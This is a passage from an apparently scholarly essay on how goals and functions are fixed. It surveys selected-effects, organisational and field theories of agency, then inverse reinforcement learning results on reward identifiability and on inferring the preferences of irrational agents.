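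Neander looks at what makes the eye produce the signal. A normal frog's visual system does not respond to how nutritious something is, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. It favoured frogs whose eyes responded to small, dark, moving things, so the signal represents things of that kind. The eye also responds to light on the retina, but only as a means of responding to the thing itself, so the signal does not represent the light. On this view, snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

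Paul Pietroski's invented example of the kimu shows what this disagreement means for goals. Kimu are colour-blind, but a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it gets kimu out of the valley. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, while on Neander's it means red.

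Pietroski points out that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. That may be so, but avoiding snorf can't be why a kimu runs toward the flag. The flag example seems to count against Millikan if we want to know what the kimu itself is after.

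Millikan would probably say the berry robots' signals are about ripe berries, while Neander would say they are about red things. But Neander's theory is about what an animal perceives, which can differ from what it is trying to get. One could agree with her that the frog sees a small dark thing and still say that the snap is for food.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor denied that selection could settle what a frog's detector is for. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's pond were small, dark, moving things, and that nothing else in the pond fit that description. Snapping at flies would then be exactly as useful to frogs as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could describe the detector as being for either, and the history of selection would give us no reason to prefer one description. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it is not an objective fact.

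The usual reply uses Sober's notion of *selection for*, which distinguishes a property that helps an animal survive from one that only accompanies it. Hearts have always both pumped and thumped, but selection favoured them for pumping because only the pumping helped animals survive. Likewise, every fly the frogs caught may have buzzed, but the buzzing didn't feed them.

Food made a difference to which frogs survived, but the buzzing of the flies did not. Frogs would have eaten just as well if the flies had been silent, whereas frogs that snapped at everything small and dark would have gone hungry if the pond had been full of small dark pellets.

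This answers Fodor's original argument, but it doesn't settle which goal the frog has, because the colour of the flies also made a difference. If the flies had been too pale to detect, frogs would have missed them. Neander gives an example of selection favouring many effects at once. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to richer pasture and eat better, which makes it healthier and more likely to have young. Selection favoured the gene because of all these steps. In the frog, the detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog to catch them, which fed it, which helped it to reproduce. Each of these effects helps explain why the detector exists today, so we can't use causal roles or counterfactuals to choose between them.

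Fodor later turned to properties that cannot occur separately. Any closed plane figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so no animal could have benefited from responding to one and not the other. Similarly, he assumed that by a law of nature, every creature with a heart has a kidney. The encyclopedia replies that if two such properties have the same causal powers, they are arguably one property under two descriptions, and a theory of what thoughts refer to need not separate them. If their causal powers differ, as with hearts and kidneys, they can play different parts in selection.

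Philosophers disagree about which effect in the series counts as the function. Nicholas Agar combines the properties and says that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Price proposes rules for picking out one correct function. Dennett thinks there is no fact about which function is correct, and that this does no harm. Papineau agrees about creatures without distinct beliefs and desires, which may include frogs, but human desires still need to be explained.

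Someone who wants to identify goals by selection can't accept the whole series, because it ends in reproduction. For the berry robots, it runs from red things to ripe berries, a high score and copies, the same four candidates we started with. Millikan and Neander each have a reason to stop earlier, but their reasons depend on how the ancestral frogs' eyes and tongues worked, not only on which frogs survived.

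### When learning does the selecting

Dretske also thought that history gives inner states their content, but for the states that explain behaviour, he meant history within the individual's own lifetime. On his account, one thing *indicates* another if, under the right background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells. Indication can't be mistaken, because if squirrels ring the bell too, its ringing doesn't indicate a visitor. But something can have the *function* of indicating and fail to perform it. For Dretske, an inner state represents food if some process recruited it to cause a movement because it indicated food.

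Dretske saw that natural selection might not make such functions definite enough. Some ocean bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which steer them down into mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. They seem to have made a mistake about where the oxygen is, but we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Adding a light sensor wouldn't help, because the bacteria's internal state could then represent "this magnetic direction or dim light".

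In 1986 Dretske proposed that only learning could remove this ambiguity. Suppose a dog learns to expect dinner from the sound of a tin, and later from footsteps, a cupboard door and a new bowl. Because it can always learn another sign, there is no fixed list of signs that its inner state could represent instead of dinner. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes complete when the dog dies. The proposal also implies that senses that work from birth can't misrepresent anything. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Fodor objected that if a state must indicate food perfectly during learning, the dog can't make mistakes until the learning is over, which seems unlikely.

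Dretske's account moves the selector inside the agent in one sense. As the dog learns, its brain strengthens some connections and weakens others depending on the results of its behavior. The selector would be partly inside a berry robot if an engineer wired the station's count back into it. The station would still do the scoring, but the robot would change its own connections.

But the dog's training is still in its past. On Dretske's theory, a physical duplicate that had never been trained would not share the dog's goals, so those goals are not internal by the duplicate test. The case for authorship is better, since the dog's own life has shaped what it pursues, but the dog didn't decide that food would be rewarding, which is mostly a result of evolution.

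Rama's distinction between external and internal selection could help here. A young plant might grow both large and small leaves but, at certain temperatures, keep only the small ones. The selection is external if the temperature simply kills the large leaves, and internal if the plant regulates its own growth to keep the leaves that suit the temperature. By this standard, learning that only reinforces whatever behavior the surroundings reward would be external selection, even though it happens in the brain.

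### Dennett and Millikan on interpretation

All these theories assume that we can establish what selection favoured without first interpreting selection as having a purpose. Dennett denies this. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a reply to the commentators Bennett and Jon Ringen, he argues that biologists explaining traits and psychologists explaining actions give the same kind of explanation. Both rely on idealised assumptions about what it would be sensible to do. Ringen had claimed that principles of optimal design predict how snails castrated by a parasitic worm will evolve in response. Dennett answers that the principles predict only that the best response will evolve or it won't. If it doesn't, the snails may die out and take the parasite with them, or the two may go on as they are. We can identify the reasons for what happened only in hindsight.

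Millikan thinks Dennett has the order wrong, and that the intentional stance depends on the more basic design stance. Someone who predicts an animal's behaviour by treating it as rational has seen only a few of its actions, and needs a reason to expect the rest to be sensible too. Millikan compares this to finding that the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought the marks had the right sort of history, such as having been drawn as a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions are evidence of more to come only because we assume that selection, or something selection produced, made the animal sensible.

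She also says that not every predictable effect of behaviour is a goal. Her example is William, who tries to impress people by belittling their accomplishments next to his own. Anyone who knows him can predict that he will insult people, but he is not trying to.

Dennett and Millikan also disagree about how much selection leaves undetermined. Dennett follows W. V. Quine, who argued that there can be more than one correct way to interpret what a person means. How we interpret one belief depends on how we interpret others, so we could reinterpret the whole set together. Millikan replies that selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences, so there is no such set to reinterpret. Selection can still leave a function unclear, but only in individual cases, such as a peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. Lacking evidence about what selection favoured doesn't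 mean there is no fact about it.

This last point answers the snail argument well. Dennett shows that we can't predict what selection will favour, but there may still be a fact about what it did favour. Millikan's reasoning about the frog implies that the berry robots' signals are not about red things, but it may leave vague whether they are about berries, ripe fruit or whatever the station accepts. That is still a choice between goals that fit the same history, though a much narrower one than Dennett allows.

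### How general is a function?

In *Internal perspectivalism*, Jason Winning (2020) treats this sort of vagueness as more serious. Winning imagines mice whose ears have become especially sensitive to one band of sound, because the hawks that hunt them are noisy in that band. The mice have gained almost nothing from hearing anything else. Then a mutation makes some hawks almost silent in the band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its ear is malfunctioning if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, or predators in general, but working properly if selection favoured it for detecting hawks that are noisy in that band, or sounds in general. All these descriptions fit the past equally well, and Winning argues that we choose between them by intuition.

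Griffiths and a colleague had called such indeterminacy harmless, because more and less abstract descriptions of selection complement one another. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, replies that the mouse's ear can't be both broken and working. When an animal does one thing by doing another, Neander's rule is to prefer the most mechanistic description. Winning says the rule doesn't apply to the mice, but this seems hasty. The mice detected hawks by detecting noise in the band, so the rule appears to favour the noise. The rule doesn't help with the choice between "hawks" and "predators", though.

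Millikan's essay also suggests a partial reply. She holds that animals' mechanisms work only in the conditions that supported them in the past, and noisy hawks were one of those conditions. The ear would then be healthy but in the wrong surroundings, much as failing to tell identical twins apart does not make our ability to recognise faces defective. This is a plausible account of whether the ear is malfunctioning, but it does not settle whether the ear's function is to detect hawks or to detect predators.

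Winning (2019) argues that the same problem affects every theory that does not tie functions to a perspective, including Cummins's. When fingers hold a cigarette, their contribution could be gripping cigarettes, holding something the body is about to consume, or pressing on an object from opposite sides. A finger might lose one of these abilities and keep another. Winning finds a similar problem in theories based on self-maintenance. An observer could choose one description, but then functions would depend on the observer's interests.

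Winning proposes looking for a standard that the system itself enforces. Even a system without a mind can respond to some differences and ignore others, and it may check its parts and act against those that fail. What it treats as a failure then determines how general the function is, without any outside observer. On this proposal, a simple berry robot would probably have no such standard, because nothing in it checks its performance. The yard as a whole might have one, since the station accepts ripe berries and rejects everything else. Winning allows that defenders of the selected-effects account may still find their own answer.

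### Selection without an outside force

Rama proposes to keep selected functions but change what counts as selection. He objects to *externalism* about evolution, the view that variation is random with respect to what would be useful and that only selection by the environment makes organisms well adapted.

Rama argues that a selected-effects account that relies on externalism can't fully explain why traits exist. Organisms have to rebuild each trait in every generation, and they adjust as they grow. When the plant *Polygonum cespitosum* invaded North America, it changed its shape, physiology and reproduction in response to new conditions, and the new variants spread quickly. An externalist account also can't easily accommodate traits that are neither selected nor accidental. If a zebra's stripes came from the way chemicals form patterns in growing skin, and helped no zebra to reproduce, they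 would have no selected function, but they wouldn't be an accident either.

Rama's alternative puts function before selection. If stripes deter flies, an externalist would say that they arose by chance and gained this function when selection favoured them for it. Rama suggests that they could instead have arisen through development that already served to deter flies, and that selection then favoured striped zebras because of this function. Artiga's four conditions would still hold, but there would be "no selection without function". Rama says that nobody has yet worked out a complete account of this kind.

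Millikan and Neander could accept much of this. They can accept that each zebra grows its own stripes, and say that a trait without a selected function has no function, whether or not the trait is an accident. The reversal is harder for them to accept. If the stripes had the function of deterring flies before any zebra had benefited from it, past selection can't have given them that function. The function would have to come from something about the zebra at the time, such as how the stripes helped keep it alive, which is where the organisational account begins.

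## Goals fixed by self-maintenance or by present surroundings

If a zebra's stripes can have a function before any zebra has benefited from them, that function must come from something about the living animal. According to the organisational account, it comes from the animal's need to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) explain the idea in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* with a much simpler example, a candle flame.

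A candle flame maintains the conditions for the burning that produces it. It keeps the temperature high enough, vaporises wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence *closure*. A rock lacks closure because it doesn't have to do anything to remain a rock.

They argue that closure lets us explain why a process exists by citing what it does, without mentioning ancestors. For example, the wax keeps burning partly because burning gives off heat. They also use closure to define norms and goals. Because the system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, they take the conditions of its existence as the norms for its activity, and the stable states in which it can exist as its goals.

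A flame therefore has goals of a sort, but Mossio and colleagues deny that its parts have functions. In their account, parts have functions only if the system is also *differentiated*, meaning that it makes distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. A cell, for example, makes and maintains both a membrane, which keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and DNA, which serves as a template for proteins that decay quickly and need replacing. Later versions of the account are based on a closure of *constraints*, meaning that the constraints in a living thing help to produce one another. A constraint is anything that limits or channels a process, as a membrane or an enzyme does.

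On this account, a trait has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and the system is differentiated. The heart qualifies because pumping blood keeps the body alive, the body builds and maintains the heart, and the body has many other organs with other jobs. The heart also satisfies Wright's formula. It is there because it pumps, since the animal would die, and the heart with it, if the pumping stopped.

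Swampman's heart almost qualifies from the start. Lightning produced it, but his body immediately begins to maintain it. The berry robots' networks don't qualify, because the robots neither make nor repair them.

Some effects that selection never favoured can count as functions. A heart's thump has a secondary function if doctors use it to diagnose patients and so help keep them, and their hearts, alive. A trait that selection favoured loses its function once it no longer does anything useful. Oxygen and food are useful to an animal, but they have no function in this sense because its body doesn't produce them.

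A part malfunctions if the body still makes and maintains it but it has stopped contributing to the body's self-maintenance. This test is hard to apply to a person who goes blind, because she finds other ways of getting around and her body may then maintain itself perfectly well without sight. To say that her eyes are defective, we have to compare her with a class of systems in which eyes contribute by seeing. Mossio and colleagues accept that the class depends on context, but they hold that the answer isn't arbitrary once someone has specified the context. The class helps set the standard for how her eyes should work, as ancestors do in the selected-effects account, because her body's present organisation can't set that standard alone.

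### When a living thing acts

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the name *autopoiesis* to the idea that living things make themselves. They described a cell as a network of reactions that produces its own components, including the membrane around it. But not everything that happens in a self-making body is something the organism does. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to have individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and their definition adds adaptive regulation.

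*Individuality* means that the system sets its own boundary, as a cell does. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. We can't always establish this by asking where the energy comes from, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about which changes come first don't always help either. Gravity dominates the descent of someone who dives off a cliff and of someone who falls off it, but only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker condition. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

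dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Here Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. These two equations treat agent and environment alike. The asymmetry comes from a third, which holds only during some interval T:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

An agent's state changes some of the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings. A diver, for example, uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and gravity then pulls her down.

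*Normativity* means that what the agent does can succeed or fail by a standard, or norm, of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they can't succeed or fail by any norm of hers, so they aren't actions. A kitten has to stay warm to live, so a cat that warms her kitten satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three requirements.

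In the full definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment *adaptively*, in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. An organisation is autonomous if each of its processes depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated.

The norm is supposed to come from this precariousness. A bacterium's reactions will run down unless it takes in food, so it has to do something to go on existing, whether or not anyone is watching. If it swims away from the food it needs, it has failed by a standard that its own organisation sets, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes the result as a kind of causation in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

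The inference from "an organism will die unless it eats" to "it ought to eat" is doubtful. A snowman will melt unless it stays cold, but nobody thinks it has failed when it melts. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can reply that a snowman does nothing to stay cold, whereas a bacterium exists only because of what it does. This difference is real, but it shows only that the bacterium's activity keeps it in existence. The same activity also leads to reproduction, so defenders still have to show that persistence is the right standard for judging it.

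If we grant the step, the account narrows the possible goals. If a chemist adds a substance that attracts the bacterium but can't nourish it, swimming toward it would be an error, because it does nothing for the bacterium's upkeep. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes the same kind of error. The account also gives a reason to treat survival, rather than reproduction, as the final goal, which past selection alone does not. But it still leaves several candidates, since catching flies, getting food and staying alive all contribute to the frog's upkeep.

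### A flame, a bee and a parent

The candle flame is a test of whether the organisational account attributes functions to too many things. Mossio and colleagues argue that a flame is not differentiated, even though it seems to contribute to its own upkeep in three ways, by heating wax, keeping up the temperature and drawing in air. They say its chemical reactions all converge on one pattern, the flame itself, and that it makes no separate structures to do separate jobs. Yet somebody could describe the hot zone by the wick and the column of rising air as two structures. Unless there is a fact about how finely to describe a flame, whether its parts have functions depends partly on the observer.

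The definition from Barandiaran and colleagues gives a firmer reason not to call the flame an agent. A bacterium changes its swimming when food runs low, but a flame that is short of air burns lower, which doesn't bring it more air.

A sterile worker bee looks like an easier case, because the self-maintenance account doesn't require her to have young. Her gut and heart keep her alive, and she keeps them going. But she also feeds larvae that aren't her own, and she may die stinging an animal that threatens the hive. Neither behavior seems to contribute to her own upkeep, though the selected-effects account can explain both by the benefit to her relatives.

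A parent that dies for its young raises the same difficulty. If a bird's goal is to maintain herself, she makes a mistake when she dies attacking a snake to save her eggs, even if the attack goes as such attacks usually do. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive traits have no function for the individual. A bird's ovaries don't keep her alive, and the chick they help to produce doesn't maintain them.

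They reply that individuals may be parts of larger self-maintaining systems, such as a line of descent or an ecological network. Individuals maintain the larger system, which in turn produces and maintains individuals, so ovaries could have a function within it. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) returns to the problem and still defines a function as a contribution to the organisation that maintains the trait.

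This may explain what ovaries are for, but it makes it less clear whose goal the bird is pursuing. If the attack counts as a success only for the line of descent, then the goal seems to belong to the line, even though the bird attacked the snake. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests a way to treat the goal as the bird's own. On this view, an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. Raising young could belong to a bird's way of life even if it kills her. This standard is vaguer, though, since two biologists who agree about what keeps a bird alive might still describe its way of life differently.

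### Habits with norms of their own

Some habits persist even though they don't benefit the body. A smoker may light a cigarette after every meal. Judged by the health of her lungs, each cigarette is a mistake, but she smokes skilfully and buys another packet when one runs out. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that patterns of perception and action can have their own norms, distinct from the body's. They compare a habit to a riverbed. Water deepens the bed, which then guides the water, and each repetition of a habit reinforces whatever in the nerves, muscles and surroundings makes the next one likely.

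Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. A fuller kind of norm appears when many habits depend on one another. A smoker's cigarette may go with her coffee, her breaks at work and the friends she meets outside, and dropping any of these can weaken the others. Such a network of habits has to keep itself going, much as a cell does, and Barandiaran and Rama treat its maintenance as the highest goal of behaviour.

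More particular goals lie below this one. Barandiaran and Rama start from the idea that a goal is an *attractor*, a state toward which a system tends from many starting points, as a ball tends toward the bottom of a bowl. On its own, this definition would make error impossible, because whatever state an animal ended up in would have been its goal. It would also make death the ultimate goal of every living thing. They therefore treat goals as temporary and define each by its place among the others.

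Their example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in her favourite kind of glass. She finds no ginger ale in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets some at a café. Then she looks for the glass in the kitchen cabinet and finds it by the sink. If every attempt had failed, she would have had to give up that drink and find another way to feel at home at the party. On this account, behaviour is goal-directed only if the agent begins it in relation to a goal, can adjust it when something gets in the way instead of blindly repeating the same movement, and ends it in a way that depends on whether the goal was reached.

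This helps us tell goals apart, because what someone does after a failure is evidence of what she wanted. A guest who settles for iced tea probably wanted a cold drink, while one who walks to the café wanted ginger ale. Bennett's test for the animal that snaps at bark uses the same kind of evidence. The smoker is a harder case, because her smoking succeeds by the standard of her web of habits and fails by the standard of her body. Both maintain themselves, so we can't tell from self-maintenance alone which standard is hers.

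### A field that surrounds the agent

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, think that theories of this kind are wrong about where an entity's direction comes from. They think an entity pursues a goal because a larger *field* surrounds and guides it. They follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in recognising goal-directed behaviour by its persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if the entity returns to its path after something knocks it off, and plastic if the entity can find that path from different starting points.

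Dung beetles show both signs when they carry dung away from a pile, where other beetles might steal it. They steer by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters used shields to block the beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. A beetle needs its brain to use the light, but Babcock and McShea argue that no mechanism in the brain could supply new information about which way to go.

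They apply the same reasoning to the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. In a food gradient, where food is more concentrated toward one side, it makes longer runs when it meets more food, so on average it moves toward the richer side. It does this from many starting points and recovers if something pushes it back. The bacterium's internal machinery drives its flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it, but the gradient provides the direction.

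Without a gradient, the same bacterium still runs and tumbles but makes no progress in any direction. Babcock and McShea hold that it has *more* agency here than in the gradient. For them, agency is control of the self by the self, and it requires larger structures inside an organism to direct smaller ones. In the gradient, an external field helps control where the bacterium goes. Without one, the bacterium is fully in control, but it has nothing to aim at and eventually starves. Babcock and McShea embrace this result because they think organisms do best by giving up some agency to their surroundings. They expect that Moreno and Mossio would not count the aimless swimming as agency, because it doesn't help the bacterium maintain itself.

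Babcock and McShea's theory counts far more things as goal-directed than the organisational account does. On their theory, a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom, but it has almost no agency. A hurricane has some agency, because its rotating winds direct the eye that forms inside it. They also allow that, for many behaviours, an insect colony may be the agent and each insect mainly a part. That would fit the example of the worker bee, whose care for the larvae would then be part of what the colony does.

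The gradient explains how the bacterium finds its way, but it can't by itself determine what the bacterium seeks. A bacterium repelled by the same chemical would swim the opposite way through the same gradient. Babcock and McShea accept that whether an entity responds to a field depends on its internal mechanisms, and the same must be true of whether it moves toward the source or away. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the bacterium detects only a concentration that rises and falls over time, so the gradient's spatial pattern is apparent only to observers.

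Field theory also offers no obvious reason to call it a mistake when a bacterium swims toward something that can't feed it. The berry robots' field would presumably be the red light that reaches their cameras. A red ball would add to this field just as a berry does, so a robot that fetched the ball would simply be following the field.

### Is selected behaviour self-caused?

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* objects to any theory that defines agency as the capacity for goal-directed behaviour. If natural selection has shaped that behaviour, the paper argues, the organism no more causes it than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing. An organism's behaviour is a function of everything it senses. If selection kept this function because it worked in past situations of the same type, then selection determined beforehand what the organism would do. The evolutionary biologist Ernst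 Mayr took a similar view in 1961 when he wrote that a migrating bird acts purposefully because something has "programmed" it to. The objection also applies to self-maintenance, because selection could have shaped each ability by which an organism maintains itself.

On this reasoning, evolution explains goals, and biologists may not need goals to explain anything else. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) for a related complaint, that biologists often use "agency" as an intuitive label for behaviour they don't yet understand, and that no experiment could show the label to be wrong. The demand for tests is fair, but a goal that evolution explains can still explain behaviour. For example, a gazelle may have run because it was avoiding a lion, even if selection may be the reason gazelles avoid lions.

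The paper itself proposes that an organism acts for itself when it *deliberates*, which means weighing several goals and choosing a course of action that none of them determines. It compares two judges deciding sentences. The first follows a rule that reduces a sentence by 25% for three mitigating factors and by 30% for four. This judge only calculates, and whoever wrote the rule did the deliberating. The second considers everything about the case and chooses a sentence that no rule fixed in advance.

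The paper uses the idea of *symmetry breaking* from physics to describe this without assuming a mind. When hot iron cools below a certain temperature, each region of it becomes magnetised in some direction, although neither the laws of physics nor the iron's initial state favoured any direction. In the paper's biological example, a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. Selection has given the gazelle one mechanism for feeding and another for escaping, and when the lion is at a certain distance, the two are evenly balanced. Whatever the gazelle then does breaks the tie, and the paper counts this as the gazelle's own doing.

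A sceptic could say the same of a rock balanced on the edge of a cliff until the wind tips it over. The paper replies that Newton's laws determine how the rock will respond to the wind, whereas selection may not have determined how this gazelle would respond to this lion. The gazelle's choice can have causes, including the sight of the lion, as long as selection didn't determine the choice in advance.

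Gazelles, however, have grazed near lions for a very long time, so selection could easily have favoured those that stopped eating at the right distance. It could also have set how strongly hunger and fear affect a gazelle, and if the stronger one wins, little is left for the gazelle to decide. The model is more convincing when an animal meets something its ancestors never encountered. Even then, the goals of feeding and staying safe are given in the model, mostly by selection, and the animal only chooses between them.

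### Separating autonomy, goals and agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to state conditions for agency that biologists could test. They agree with the organisational account that an organism makes the constraints it depends on, but add that it can't make them all at once. An enzyme, for example, acts on reactions, breaks down and needs replacing, and these processes happen at different speeds. They diagram such an organisation over time, delete particular relations, and ask what the weaker organisation could still do.

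They use the results to separate four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if it maintains or restores the states that support its viability, meaning its capacity to go on existing as the system it is. It is an agent if it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what might happen. It is open-ended if it can remake its own means of sensing and acting, and even the norms that define its future viability. The conditions differ in which relations an organisation maintains, not only in how fast things happen, though timescales matter to all four. Some of the weaker organisations can't be ranked against each other, so the conditions don't form a single series of evolutionary steps.

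López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that Barandiaran and colleagues make agency too easy to attain, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also hold a steady state. This is a little unfair, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to set its own norms, which a thermostat doesn't do. The more important difference is anticipation. A bacterium that makes longer runs when it meets more food might be anticipating more ahead or only reacting to what it has just met. Both would produce the same swimming in a steady gradient, so an experimenter could only tell them apart in conditions where recent food is a poor guide to what comes next.

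## What behaviour alone can determine

Suppose an experimenter who wants to know whether a bacterium anticipates food could test it under every possible condition, so that she knew its entire policy. Computer scientists have studied how much this would tell her about its goal. Much of their work concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a program learns a policy that earns a lot of reward. In the inverse task, the program observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. An engineer might use it on recordings of people driving, to try to learn what the drivers want rather than copy their every movement.

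### Rewards that fit the same policy

A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The zero reward function assigns 0 to everything, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal for it. A robot that fetches berries and one that drives in circles both follow optimal policies for this function. If we require only that a system's behaviour be optimal for its goal, we can describe any system as indifferent to everything.

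We could rule out the zero reward, but other rewards are harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot is either in the yard or at the gate, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the gate, and each step of delay halves a reward's value. Its best policy is to go to the gate and stay there.

Now give each place a number, called its *potential*, say 4 for the yard and 0 for the gate. For every step, add half the potential of the place where the step ends and subtract the potential of the place where it starts. In symbols, with Φ for the potential and γ for the discount (here one half), the new reward for a step from s to s′ is:

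R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The totals below assume that the robot acts as well as possible after the step.

| Step | Old reward | Added term | New reward | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the yard | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Yard to gate | 1 | −4 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Stay at the gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gate to yard | 0 | +2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The robot still gets a higher total by going to the gate and staying there, though someone who read only the new rewards might think its goal was to be in the yard. It gets 2 for leaving the gate and only 1 for staying, and when it is in the yard it loses less by staying than by leaving. But adding the term lowers each total by the potential of the place where the robot starts, whatever the robot does next, so the best action doesn't change.

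Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that terms of this kind never change which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policies the same.

This ambiguity may be fairly harmless. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding such a term and multiplying all rewards by a positive number rescales and shifts the total reward for a whole run. Two reward functions related in this way rank all runs from a given starting point in the same order. They arguably express the same goal, much as an employee can earn the same salary with more of it paid in advance.

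A more serious gap is that behaviour doesn't reveal how much an agent would value things it never encounters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that act somewhat randomly but choose better actions more often. Their behaviour is more informative because it shows how much better one action is than another. In a fixed environment, it determines the reward function except for potential-based terms and the rewards for things that never happen. If no yellow berry ever appears in the yard, the robots' behaviour there doesn't show how much they would value one.

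### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the agent is optimal or makes random errors of a known kind. People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer may not know which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows an agent's environment and its complete policy, but not how well the agent pursues its goal. They call whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the agent's skills and biases, a *planner*. Formally, a planner is a function from reward functions to policies. A planner p and a reward function R together explain the behaviour of an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

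Any reward function can explain any policy if we pair it with a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. A less extreme example is a chess player who loses every game. She may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose and be very good at it.

If we knew a berry robot was optimal, we could find out whether it was after berries or red things by testing it in yards where the berries and the red things are different objects. But if we don't know how rational it is, new yards may not help, because anything it does there could be a mistake. Rolling a red ball into the yard did not settle the question for this reason.

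A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function, and find that this doesn't solve the problem. They describe three strange explanations that work for any policy:

- The agent has the zero reward function, and its planner always returns the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does in each state and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
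- The agent has the negative of that reward function, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If a planner and reward function explain a policy, we can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Given that program, each of the strange explanations takes only a few more lines to write, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

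The explanation we would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their goals would have to include the size of this bias for each product. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody has an exact definition of a sensible explanation. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list, have short programs.

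"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that if a planner and reward function explain a policy, so do their negatives, which take only a slightly longer program to describe. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants money and pursues it sensibly, or hates money and gets every choice wrong. This argument doesn't depend on what counts as sensible.

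Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, we need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about one another's goals, they must already share some of these assumptions. Dennett's intentional stance starts from one of them, that the system is rational.

### Attributing beliefs and goals together

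A person who walks to an empty fridge may want food and wrongly believe there is some inside. Inverse reinforcement learning usually ignores such cases by assuming that the environment is known and only the goal is unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) instead consider a theorist who has to attribute beliefs and a goal at the same time.

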